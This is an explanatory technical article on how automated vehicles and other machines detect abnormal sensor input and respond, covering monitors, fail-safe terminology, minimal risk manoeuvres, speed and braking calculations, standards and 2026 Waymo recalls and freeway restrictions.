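# How automated vehicles, aircraft and robots react when an abnormal input is detected

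## Safe states and the time between detection and reaction

Automated vehicles, aircraft and robots act on sensor data, and their designers can foresee only part of what that data will contain. Many of these machines therefore carry a monitor, which is software or circuitry that checks the incoming data or the machine's own output and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. The machine must then respond, for example by slowing down slightly, stopping, calling on a person or switching to a simpler controller. Some machines have no safe way to stop, so they have to keep operating with spare equipment. A fallback is whatever takes over, or whatever the machine does instead, when normal operation can no longer be trusted. Its purpose is to reach a safe state, a way of operating that poses no unreasonable risk.

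### From a strange image to a standing car

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 108 km/h when smoke from a grass fire drifts across the road. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes machines like this as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The camera captures a grey, low-contrast image. A neural network identifies lanes and vehicles in the image, a planner chooses a path, and low-level controllers turn the path into steering and braking. A monitor checks the network's input and raises an alarm because the image is "out of distribution", meaning unlike the images on which the network was trained. Decision logic then picks a reaction, and the car carries it out. The car may end up back at full speed beyond the smoke, or stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard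 lights flashing.

Any step from detection to reaction can fail, including the alarm itself. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor input of a driving model and counted a change in the model's written reasoning as an alarm. Under mild noise, this alarm caught 78.7% of the cases in which the planned path strayed by more than five metres, with false alarms in 4.1% of the harmless cases. Under severe noise, it caught 63.3%, and false alarms rose to 27.1%. The test also supplied a clean copy of every image for comparison, which no car on the road has.

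An alarm can also correctly flag an abnormal input that poses no danger. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies cameras that find the runway for a landing aircraft. Following earlier work by Guerin and colleagues, it describes the out-of-distribution alarm as a rough proxy, at best, for actual error. In the example, the alarm may go off while the network still finds every vehicle in the smoke, and stay silent on a clear day when the network misses one.

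A justified alarm can still lead to a dangerous reaction. The decision logic can choose badly, for instance by braking hard for a thin haze when a lorry is close behind. The reaction can also depend on the input in doubt, since pulling over requires a view of the next lane and the camera obscured by smoke may be the only source of it. Or the car can do everything its designers intended and stop inside the smoke, where the next driver may see it too late.

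All this uses up road. If the monitor needs a time $t_m$ to raise the alarm and the decision logic a time $t_d$ to choose, and the car then brakes from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $a$, it comes to rest after a distance

$$d = v\,(t_m + t_d) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 108 km/h (30 metres per second), with half a second for each step and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a vehicle travels 30 metres before braking and 150 metres while braking, so it stops after 180 metres and 11 seconds. Waiting one more second for further images to confirm the alarm adds another 30 metres, so reducing false alarms often means a longer stopping distance.

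### One alarm, three possible causes

The best reaction depends on why the picture turned grey. If the camera is breaking down, driving on will not fix it, so the car should stop relying on it and probably end the trip. If the camera works and the smoke is real, slowing down gives the car more time to respond to what it can see, and the view may clear in half a minute. If somebody is manipulating the input, with a bright light or a forged signal, other sensors may also be under attack, and an emergency stop may be what the attacker wants. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces how such induced errors pass from perception and localisation into planning and control.

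Two safety standards cover the accidental causes. ISO 26262 deals with electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, and ISO 21448 with systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the known problems of cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) by standard. They place hardware, calibration and software defects under ISO 26262, and rain, glare, dirt and stray reflections under ISO 21448.

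That division is clear in theory but hard to apply when a monitor has only images to work from. Dario and colleagues write that any disturbance reaches the learned component only through its data, where most faults have no recognisable signature. In a road test reported in *VALISENS* (2025), an object detector's mean average precision (a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1) was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf over part of the lens. The leaf could be wiped off, yet it reduced accuracy far more than the broken lens did, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to its cause.

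Combining sensors helps the car keep going but can make faults harder to diagnose. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods, which merge several sensors into one picture of the surroundings, mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one it is or what is wrong with it. Hardware defects and external causes can also interact. Moisture gets in through a cracked lens and condenses, and a laser from outside can permanently destroy camera pixels.

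*VALISENS* also trained a classifier to recognise camera anomalies, and it did well in offline tests. But such a classifier can only identify the kinds of anomaly it was trained on, and an attacker has every reason to produce a different kind, or one that looks like ordinary dirt. In the first second or two, the car therefore usually needs a reaction that is tolerable under all three explanations. Easing off the accelerator meets that requirement more often than an emergency stop does.

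### What counts as safe

Engineers are inconsistent in how they use "fail-" terms to describe what a system does after a fault. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the literature and proposes stricter definitions. It starts with the safe state, defined as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". This definition allows some risk, up to a threshold. A fault-free car cruising at full speed is therefore in a safe state, while a stopped car may not be.

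They then assign each combination of faults $f$ a number $o(f)$, which is 1 if the system can stay in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it can stay in a safe state but no longer does its job, and −1 otherwise. If the system still does its job, they compare its available performance $p_a$ with the nominal performance $p_{nom}$ of a fault-free system.

| Term | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
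| Fail-operational | $o(f)=1$, $p_a \ge p_{nom}$ | Carries on as if nothing had happened |
| Fail-degraded | $o(f)=1$, $p_a < p_{nom}$ | Carries on with less, like an engine in limp-home mode |
| Fail-safe | $o(f)=0$ | Gives up its job and moves to a defined, safe condition |
| Fail-unsafe | $o(f)=-1$ | Cannot maintain a safe state |

Their example is a steering system with two electric motors and no mechanical link to the steering wheel. If one motor develops a fault and stops producing torque, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to drive carefully. The label therefore depends on which part of the machine it describes and which faults have occurred. A single combination of faults that the designers overlooked is enough to invalidate a claim about the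 whole system.

Many other publications use "fail-operational" more loosely, for a system that keeps a function running after a failure at least until the system reaches a safe state. This looser sense is often more useful for a whole vehicle, because after a failure the passengers usually need only enough performance to get somewhere safe.

The safe state depends on the machine. Stopping a factory arm is normally harmless, unless it is gripping someone's hand. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for traffic arriving at 30 metres per second. An airliner cannot stop until it is on the ground, so it carries redundant equipment for the functions that keep it flying. A walking robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, so cutting its power makes it fall, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Robot standards therefore distinguish stops that remove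 power from stops that keep it on. Kopetz, cited by Stolte and colleagues, makes the general point that a safe state is a property of the controlled object, not of the computer controlling it. Shutting down is correct behaviour for a flight computer that detects an error, but it helps the aircraft only if something else is flying it.

### Who performs the fallback on the road

The usual reference for road vehicles is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a person supervises throughout and performs the fallback. At Level 2, that person may get no alarm, because the automation is not required to warn of a problem (*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*).

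From Level 3 upwards, the equipment performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). Below Level 5, an ADS does this only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. Leaving that domain triggers a fallback just as a defect does, so the car in the smoke may need one even if all its components are working.

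At Level 3, a person must perform the fallback. In one of SAE's examples, an automated driving system (ADS) loses a radar and can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down, and the person must then take over. If nobody responds, a separate vehicle function can bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must perform the fallback itself. In SAE's example, a driverless city vehicle turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. A Level 3 system may do the same when a shoulder is free, but it remains Level 3 because it cannot guarantee this everywhere in its domain.

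### How good does the stopping place have to be?

An automated vehicle can use several types of minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. SAE International leaves the details open, so either stopping in the current lane or returning to the depot can qualify.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who writes on automated driving, thinks this leaves too much open. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he made two proposals. One is a hierarchy of stopping places that might count as minimal risk, depending on circumstances. From first to last, they are: wherever the vehicle already is, an active traffic lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a parking lot and the front of a hospital emergency department.

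His other proposal is to split the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best that the ADS can manage given its own limits, those of the rest of the vehicle and those of the surroundings. The *expected* condition is the best possible given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, stopping in the lane satisfies both, because no driver could reach the shoulder. But if a deer strike destroys the sensors that would show whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane meets only the attainable condition. The ADS has failed, because the rest of the vehicle and the road would have allowed it to reach the shoulder. Smith wants people to call this a failure, though he does not think it necessarily deserves blame.

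He argues that without a minimum requirement of this kind, the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can achieve at the moment, so every system that reliably stops achieves it. A feature that can only halt in its lane would then be Level 4 by definition, and Level 3 would disappear as a category.

Smith concedes that his distinction depends on someone deciding where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and a brake actuator could belong to either. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, says that a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may head for the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. On Smith's scheme the shuttle has arguably failed, since only the fault in its own sensing kept it from reaching the kerb. But at walking pace an immediate halt may well be safer,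 a difficulty he does not discuss. His distinction seems sound as a test of what an ADS can do, but less sound as a ranking of how dangerous a stop is.

The term "minimal risk condition" can overstate how safe a vehicle is. Stolte and colleagues note that a vehicle in this condition may still exceed the accepted level of risk, in which case it is not in a safe state. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June of that year the wording had become a stopped condition that reduces the risk. The United Nations now uses "mitigated risk condition" in its first global regulation for driverless systems, adopted on 24 June 2026 according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new term is more accurate, but it sets no minimum level of safety.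 Two months before the vote, SAE proposed a revision because the draft did not define an unsafe place or require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached the condition in one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis appeared to stop in intersections and active lanes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith took this as a demonstration of his point that a vehicle is arguably Level 3, whatever its maker calls it, if it pauses in live traffic where a human driver would not.

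### What any reaction has to settle

The time left to react depends on the machine and where it is. An airliner with a faulty sensor may have hours of fuel, while a car driving into smoke has only seconds, and the longer its monitor takes to confirm the problem, the less time remains. The remaining time also limits which fallbacks can work, because one that needs a person's attention is useless if the hazard arrives before the person looks up.

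A fallback also depends on which equipment can still be trusted. A plan to reach the hard shoulder assumes working brakes, steering and power, as well as some view of the lane in between. The deer strike removes that view but leaves the rest intact. In SAE's example of a Level 4 vehicle that loses its main electrical supply, the fallback works only because a backup supply survives. If one event can disable both supplies, the vehicle can't rely on that fallback.

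A person or system must also have final authority over the reaction. The designers of a Level 4 vehicle may let a passenger take the wheel during a fallback, or they may forbid it because they judge a hurried handover to be more dangerous. The same conflict over authority can arise with remote staff. Smith speculates that some of the cars in San Francisco may have received advice from remote staff and rejected all of it.

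A system also needs rules for returning to normal operation. Some of the work reviewed by Stolte and colleagues requires a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until an additional step, such as an external reset, releases it. This suits a broken camera, which may briefly seem to work again, but it is a poor rule for the smoke, because a car that waits for a technician after every patch of haze will often be stopped on the hard shoulder. However, a car that speeds up as soon as the alarm stops may brake again two seconds later, while the same lorry is still behind it.

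## Slowing down and restricting operation as uncertainty grows

The car in the smoke has several options between continuing at 108 km/h and stopping. It can slow down or leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. It can stay in its lane and not overtake, since changing lanes requires a good view of the next lane and of traffic approaching from behind. It can rely more on radar, which smoke hardly affects, and less on the camera. It can also temporarily narrow its operational design domain, for instance by ruling out motorways until someone cleans its lens. These are all forms of degraded operation, in which the trip continues with reduced speed, functions or permitted conditions.

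Slowing down needs little more than working brakes, so a car can do it almost regardless of what is wrong. Shifting weight from camera to radar helps only if the system has identified the camera as the weak sensor, and fusion methods tend to hide that. *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles* (Guo, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, compares slowing with handing control to a passenger and parking at the roadside, two other common responses at the edge of the design domain. The passenger may be unable or unwilling to take over, and a parked car can disrupt traffic and invite rear-end collisions. The thesis favours slowing, but warns that a car without good numbers for setting its speed may slow too little or too much.

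### The speed that the view allows

A car that can see 60 metres ahead should be able to stop within 60 metres. Engineers call this principle assured clear distance ahead. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* lists it among the basic safety requirements for an automated driving system, with sensor range and road geometry together limiting the safe speed.

Let $d$ now be the distance at which the car reliably detects an obstacle, and $t$ the whole delay before it brakes at a deceleration $a$. The stopping distance, calculated as in the motorway example, must then fit within $d$:

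$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

Treating this as an equality and multiplying by $2a$ gives $v^2 + 2atv - 2ad = 0$. The positive root is the highest safe speed:

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}.$$

With $a$ = 4 m/s² and $t$ = 0.5 s, the maximum speed with a 60-metre view is $-2 + \sqrt{484}$ = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. With a 30-metre view it is about 13.6 m/s, or 49 km/h, so halving the view cuts the speed by about a third. To keep driving at 30 m/s, the car would need a reliable view of 127.5 metres. One more second of delay lowers the maximum speed with a 60-metre view from 20 to 16.7 m/s.

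The hard part is knowing $d$. Czarnecki gives a sample requirement for a perception system: detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most half a second and a probability of missing them of one in a billion or less. At 4 m/s², that range supports about 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). Nobody can demonstrate such a miss rate for a kind of smoke that the network has never met, so in the cases that matter here $d$ is itself an uncertain estimate. The formula also assumes a stationary obstacle, whereas an oncoming car uses up the same distance from the other end. (Speed and separation monitoring in factories applies a similar calculation to robots and people.)

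Guo tried to measure $d$ in a driving simulator by generating scenes in varied weather and light and testing how far away object detectors could detect objects. A second simulation gave braking distances for different slopes, road surfaces and speeds. Guo then used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to train a speed controller to keep the braking distance within the detection distance. Detectors trained on extreme weather clearly outperformed general-purpose ones, and Guo reports that the controller improved both safety margins and efficiency. However, simulated fog may not degrade a camera the way real fog does.

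### From an uncertainty signal to a reaction

The simplest way to turn an uncertainty signal into a reaction is a set of thresholds. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used this method on an autonomous racing car. The signal was the entropy of a neural network's output, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability given to class $i$. Entropy is zero when the network assigns all the probability to one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. As entropy rose, the software reduced the throttle in several steps. The car slowed around fallen cones, on random track layouts and in poor visibility, and kept its speed elsewhere. The scheme fails when the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object, because entropy is then low and the car doesn't slow.

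A Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, can combine several signals. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles closely follow a human-driven one. A neural network reads speed-limit signs. A monitor called SafeML compares the colour values of each image with those of training images from the class the neural network chose. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance (roughly, the least rearrangement needed to turn one distribution into the other) and uses resampling to test whether chance could explain it. If the p-value in any of the three colour channels falls below 0.01, SafeML flags the reading as unreliable.

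The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensor readings. It assigns probabilities to six states, each with its own reaction. The table shows the results when the sign reader misreads the speed limit and the vehicle obeys the incorrect limit.

| State | Reaction | Without SafeML | SafeML raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
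| S0, fully safe | Drive normally | 42.5% | 2.4% |
| S1, safe with uncertainty | Continue with caution, keep monitoring | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| S2, warning | Drive cautiously | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| S3, elevated risk | Decelerate | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| S4, high risk | Brake hard, activate fallback | 12.9% | 21.7% |
| S5, critical perception failure | Switch to a degraded cruise control | 4.1% | 54.1% |

Without SafeML, the most probable state was "fully safe" even when the vehicle was exceeding the true limit. With an alarm, S5 was the most probable state in all eight cases that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list. Six of the eight have identical probabilities because the other inputs were normal and the alarm outweighed them, so the network's output in this test depended mostly on whether there was an alarm.

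Two of the eight alarms were false because the sign reader had been right. The study calls the resulting fallback non-disruptive, but it calculated probabilities for fixed distances and did not test how the next vehicle in the platoon would react.

A third approach leaves the decision to the planner. Suppose the camera gives a 90% probability that an object is a plastic bag and 10% that it is a child. A planner that receives only the most likely label will drive on, but one that receives both probabilities can choose the plan $u$ with the lowest expected cost, $\sum_i p_i\,C(u,i)$, where $C(u,i)$ is the cost of plan $u$ if the object is of type $i$, and it will slow down. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that pass different amounts of this uncertainty to the planner. It tested them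 on the nuPlan planning benchmark in closed loop, meaning that the planner's choices affect what happens next. The system that passed on more of the uncertainty handled complex scenarios better.

That approach depends on calibration, meaning that things given a 10% probability should turn out true about 10% of the time. If the planner gives a 10% probability to a child when the true figure is one in ten thousand, the car brakes for every bag. But a planner has an advantage over an entropy threshold, which slows the car for any confusion. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) argues that uncertainty deserves attention only if resolving it would change the plan. For example, the car may not need to react to an unidentifiable object behind a crash barrier, whatever it is.

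### Why the way back needs a different threshold

If a car's alarm comes and goes, the car may keep braking and speeding up. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to enter the cautious mode and a lower one to leave it. A car might slow when its anomaly score rises above 0.6 and speed up only after the score has stayed below 0.4 for three seconds. The car then drives slowly for a few seconds longer than necessary after the abnormal input has ended, but this is usually better than braking again.

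Accumulating evidence over several frames also helps. A classical method called CUSUM keeps a running total,

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + e_k - m),$$

where $e_k$ is the latest error and $m$ an allowance for normal error. It raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a limit $h$. With $m$ = 1 and $h$ = 3, a single error of 2 adds one point, which drains away if the following errors are small. Four such errors in a row trigger the alarm. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to predictions of how other road users will move. They found that the errors fall into distinct low and high modes depending on the driving context, so one fixed limit fits poorly. Their version identifies the current mode and adapts its limit, which reduced both false alarms and detection delay on large sets of recorded trajectories.

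### When a reaction is worth its cost

A simple rule covers the choice between reacting and continuing. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is true, $H_c$ the harm of continuing if it is, and $H_s$ the harm done by the reaction itself. If the reaction removes the hazard completely, reacting costs $H_s$ in every case, and continuing costs $pH_c$ on average. The car should therefore react when

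$$p > \frac{H_s}{H_c}.$$

How probable a hazard must be to justify a reaction depends on the harm the reaction itself causes. In an invented example, continuing into a real hazard causes 1,000 units of harm. Slowing causes 10, mostly from delay plus a small risk of being hit from behind, and stopping in a live lane causes 200. Slowing then causes less harm on average than continuing if the probability of a hazard is above 1%, and stopping does if it is above 20%. At 5%, the average harm is 50 units for continuing, 10 for slowing and 200 for stopping, so the car should slow even though the alarm is probably false.

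But slowing rarely removes a hazard completely. Suppose it prevents only 600 of the 1,000 units of loss. Its expected loss is then $10 + 400p$, which is lower than that of continuing when $p$ is above 1.7%. Stopping has a fixed loss of 200, so it beats slowing only when $p$ is above 47.5%. A fairly effective milder option therefore raises the confidence the car needs before it stops in a live lane from 20% to nearly 50%.

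Slowing down sometimes barely reduces the risk. On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi without passengers reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be impassable but "proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for such water without stopping.

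The probability $p$ is also hard to obtain. In *Lost in Fog*, more than 79% of the alarms were justified under every type of disturbance. Given the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, that is possible under severe noise only if more than half of the cases were dangerous. Suppose that on the road only one disturbed image in a hundred is dangerous. The share of justified alarms under mild noise is then

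$$p = \frac{0.787 \times 0.01}{0.787 \times 0.01 + 0.041 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%,$$

and under severe noise it is 2.3%. On the invented costs, both figures justify slowing and neither justifies a stop in a live lane. A designer who took the 79% from the test at face value would have the car stop every time.

The rule makes other assumptions that often fail. It treats the harms as fixed, although $H_s$ rises sharply when a lorry closes in from behind. It adds up harms to different people, such as a passenger's delay and a road worker's injury. It also treats the decision as final, but a car that slows has more time to check again, which is another reason to slow early. Finally, it applies only after an alarm. Under severe noise, the monitor in *Lost in Fog* missed more than a third of the dangerous cases, and no reaction threshold helps in those cases.

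### The danger of being slow

A slow car on a motorway may endanger the drivers behind it, and the stopping formula can be used to test this. Suppose the smoke limits everyone's view to 60 metres and the automated car has slowed to 20 m/s. A driver behind it is still doing 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s². That driver needs 27.5 metres to match the slower car's speed without hitting it, and can see it from 60 metres away. If the automated car had stopped in the lane, the same driver would need 157.5 metres to stop and would hit it.

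In thicker smoke the objection holds. With a view of 30 metres, the automated car slows to 13.6 m/s, and the driver behind needs 58 metres to avoid it. Slowing protects the car from hazards ahead but increases the danger from behind, which depends on the difference in speed. The problem largely disappears if everybody slows, but the car can't make that happen. It can brake gently and early, use its hazard lights and take the next exit.

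The risk of slowing down is different when the fault is in the car's own sensors. If only the lens is dirty, other drivers can see the car from far away, but they have no reason to expect a slow vehicle on a clear road. A low threshold for slowing also lets an attacker slow the car with a faint disturbance. Driving at full speed without being able to see the road is still a bad idea, but $H_s$ for slowing is not always small, and a fixed value for it will be wrong in heavy traffic.

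### Shrinking the design domain during a trip

A car can work out where and how its remaining equipment still allows it to drive, instead of choosing a reaction to each alarm. The idea goes back to Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), who proposed in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* that the running system keep a version of the operational design domain, which is normally fixed in advance, and modify it as the car's capabilities change. Czarnecki, a co-author, calls the remaining part the "Restricted Operational Domain".

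Suppose the car loses its long-range radar and its reliable detection distance falls from 130 to 60 metres. The restricted domain then includes only speeds up to 20 m/s. The car can continue as normal on a city street, but on a motorway it is now outside its domain and must slow down, leave the motorway or begin a fallback. The same fault leads to different reactions in different places, without a separate rule for each combination. Colwell's thesis on the same work, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes an implementation built to show that the approach is viable.

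Restricting operation suits a known fault better than an unfamiliar image. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector to distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside it, yet the network may never have learned it. Designers can exclude China or heavy rain from the domain, but not the signs that the network learned badly, because nobody has a map of those. An alarm about an unfamiliar image therefore doesn't show by itself which roads or conditions to rule out.

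### Restricting a whole fleet

An operator can see patterns across thousands of vehicles and restrict them all at once. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooded, higher-speed roads from its approved scope. Because the cars no longer drove in those places at those times, they did not need to recognise anything new.

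Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in 2026 after its cars reacted too little to road closures and construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, in six events, its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed for the subsequent recall of 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

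In the construction zone incidents, Waymo's robotaxis drove on where they should have slowed, stopped or stayed out. If the software failed to recognise the zone, there was no alarm to react to. If it gave priority to other hazards, it ranked its possible reactions badly, and more cautious thresholds would not necessarily have helped. Passenger Elliot Slade said his car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

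Waymo's software fix addressed both causes and also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public rides returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

On 5 November three Waymo vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to ban its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway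 rides in its other markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incident.

A fleet-wide restriction prevents freeway trips the great majority of which would have gone well, but it works even when an individual car detects no problem. Lifting the restriction is difficult, as it is for the single car leaving the smoke. Waymo changed its software or operations after the April and May events, but its cars entered closed lanes again both times. The company no longer decides alone when to resume in California, where the ban stays until Waymo satisfies the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

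## Minimal risk manoeuvres on the road

If slowing down is not enough, the car in the smoke has to abandon its trip and stop. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving it does between deciding to stop and reaching a standstill. This may take a few seconds or several minutes, and the car has to do it with whatever equipment still works.

### From the decision to the restart

Triggers for a minimal risk manoeuvre include a broken sensor, reaching the edge of the design domain, a collision, and a person in a Level 3 car not answering a takeover request. The international standard for these manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024), covers light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It does not cover the decision to begin a manoeuvre, because the industry has no agreed way to classify the causes.

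The car needs a stopping place it can reach. Its map may show a hard shoulder 300 metres ahead, but only its sensors can show whether a broken-down van is blocking it. The car warns its passengers and the traffic around it, usually with its hazard lights, and begins to brake. Its driving software must keep running because the car still has to steer and avoid obstacles on the way.

Once the car has stopped, it has to stay where it is. A parking brake will hold it on a slope even if the electrical supply runs down. The car or its operator calls for help, and the car should move again only after a check or a person has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

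### Three types of stop

ISO classifies the manoeuvres by where the car ends up. What each type needs follows largely from the movement involved.

| Type | Movement | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, straight stop | Brakes without following the lane | Brakes, and enough stability to keep pointing forwards | Leaves the lane on a curve |
| 2, in-lane stop | Brakes while steering along the lane | Brakes, steering and knowledge of where the lane runs | Leaves an obstacle in traffic |
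| 3, road-shoulder stop | Crosses to the shoulder and stops there | All of the above, a view to the side and rear, and a free shoulder | Depends on the most equipment |

The 2024 standard sets requirements and tests for the straight stop and the in-lane stop. ISO registered a project for a second part, on the road-shoulder stop, in August 2024.

A straight stop can take a car out of its lane on a curve. A car that travels a distance $d$ in a straight line while its lane curves with radius $R$ ends up about $d^2/2R$ to the side. On a motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that needs 112.5 metres to stop finishes 6.3 metres off its line, nearly two lanes away. With 0.85 metres to spare on each side, it crosses the lane marking after about a second and a half. The straight stop therefore suits low speeds, straight roads and cars that no longer have any information about the lane.

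The type of manoeuvre can change while it is under way, and the ISO standard has a clause on such changes. A car heading for the shoulder may find a van there and stop in its lane instead. If it then also loses the lane markings, it can only make a straight stop. The change can also go the other way, for instance when smoke thins and the side cameras recover. The worst time to change is halfway across a lane marking, because a car that stops there blocks two lanes. The car should therefore check the side view and the shoulder before it starts to cross, and then abandon the move only to avoid an imminent collision.

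### How hard to brake

A car travelling at 30 m/s stops in 7.5 seconds ($v/a$) and 112.5 metres ($v^2/2a$) if it brakes at 4 m/s². At 2 m/s² it needs 15 seconds and 225 metres, so it relies for twice as long on equipment that may be faulty.

If an automated car brakes gently, the driver behind is less likely to hit it. Suppose that driver is following at the same speed with a gap of 45 metres, needs 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 2 m/s², the gap never falls below about 36 metres. At 4 m/s², the driver stops 7.5 metres short of the car. At 8 m/s², which is close to a full emergency stop on a dry road, the driver hits it.

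Stopping on the shoulder takes longer than stopping in lane. If the car spends four seconds signalling and checking, five seconds moving across and only then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 16.5 seconds and 382.5 metres, more than three times the in-lane stopping distance.

### Crossing a lane with a doubtful side view

A car in the middle lane has to cross another lane to reach the shoulder. If the alarm concerns the sensors that monitor that lane, the car may hit a vehicle it can't detect if it crosses, but if it stops in the middle lane, it will be stationary in fast traffic.

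The risk of crossing a lane is roughly the probability that another vehicle is in the way multiplied by the probability that the sensors miss it. In a hypothetical example where a vehicle is in the way 20% of the time, the collision risk is 0.02% with sensors that miss one vehicle in a thousand, 2% with sensors that miss one in ten, and 20% with no working sensors. If stopping in the middle lane carries a 5% risk of a rear-end collision before help arrives, and both kinds of collision do equal harm, only the car with no working sensors should stay there.

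A scrape between two cars at similar speeds is usually milder than a 30 m/s impact with a stationary one, which favours crossing, but the unseen vehicle may be a motorcycle. The larger difficulty is that the choice depends on how often the car fails to detect other vehicles, and the alarm casts doubt on any estimate of that rate. A doubtful side view still doesn't seem enough to rule out crossing on a fast road, but a total loss of it in dense traffic does.

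A car that intends to change lanes should do so before it loses much speed. If it has already slowed to 15 m/s and traffic in the next lane approaches at 30 m/s, that traffic gains 75 metres during a five-second lane change, so the car must be able to see at least that far behind it. At 28 m/s it would need to see only 10 metres. In smoke the car can't change lanes before slowing, because it can't see far ahead and must slow down at once.

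An operator can avoid part of this problem by keeping its cars in the lane beside the shoulder whenever possible. The car then has to check only that the shoulder is free.

### What the rules require

The rules largely agree on braking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, sets a braking target of no more than 4.0 m/s² but allows harder braking after a severe failure. UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, has the same target. The figure is a compromise for people who are seated and belted. Where passengers are standing or unbelted, the EU text limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² in normal driving, though an emergency may justify more. A shuttle travelling at 12 m/s stops in 18 metres at 4.0 m/s² and in 30 metres at 2.4 m/s².

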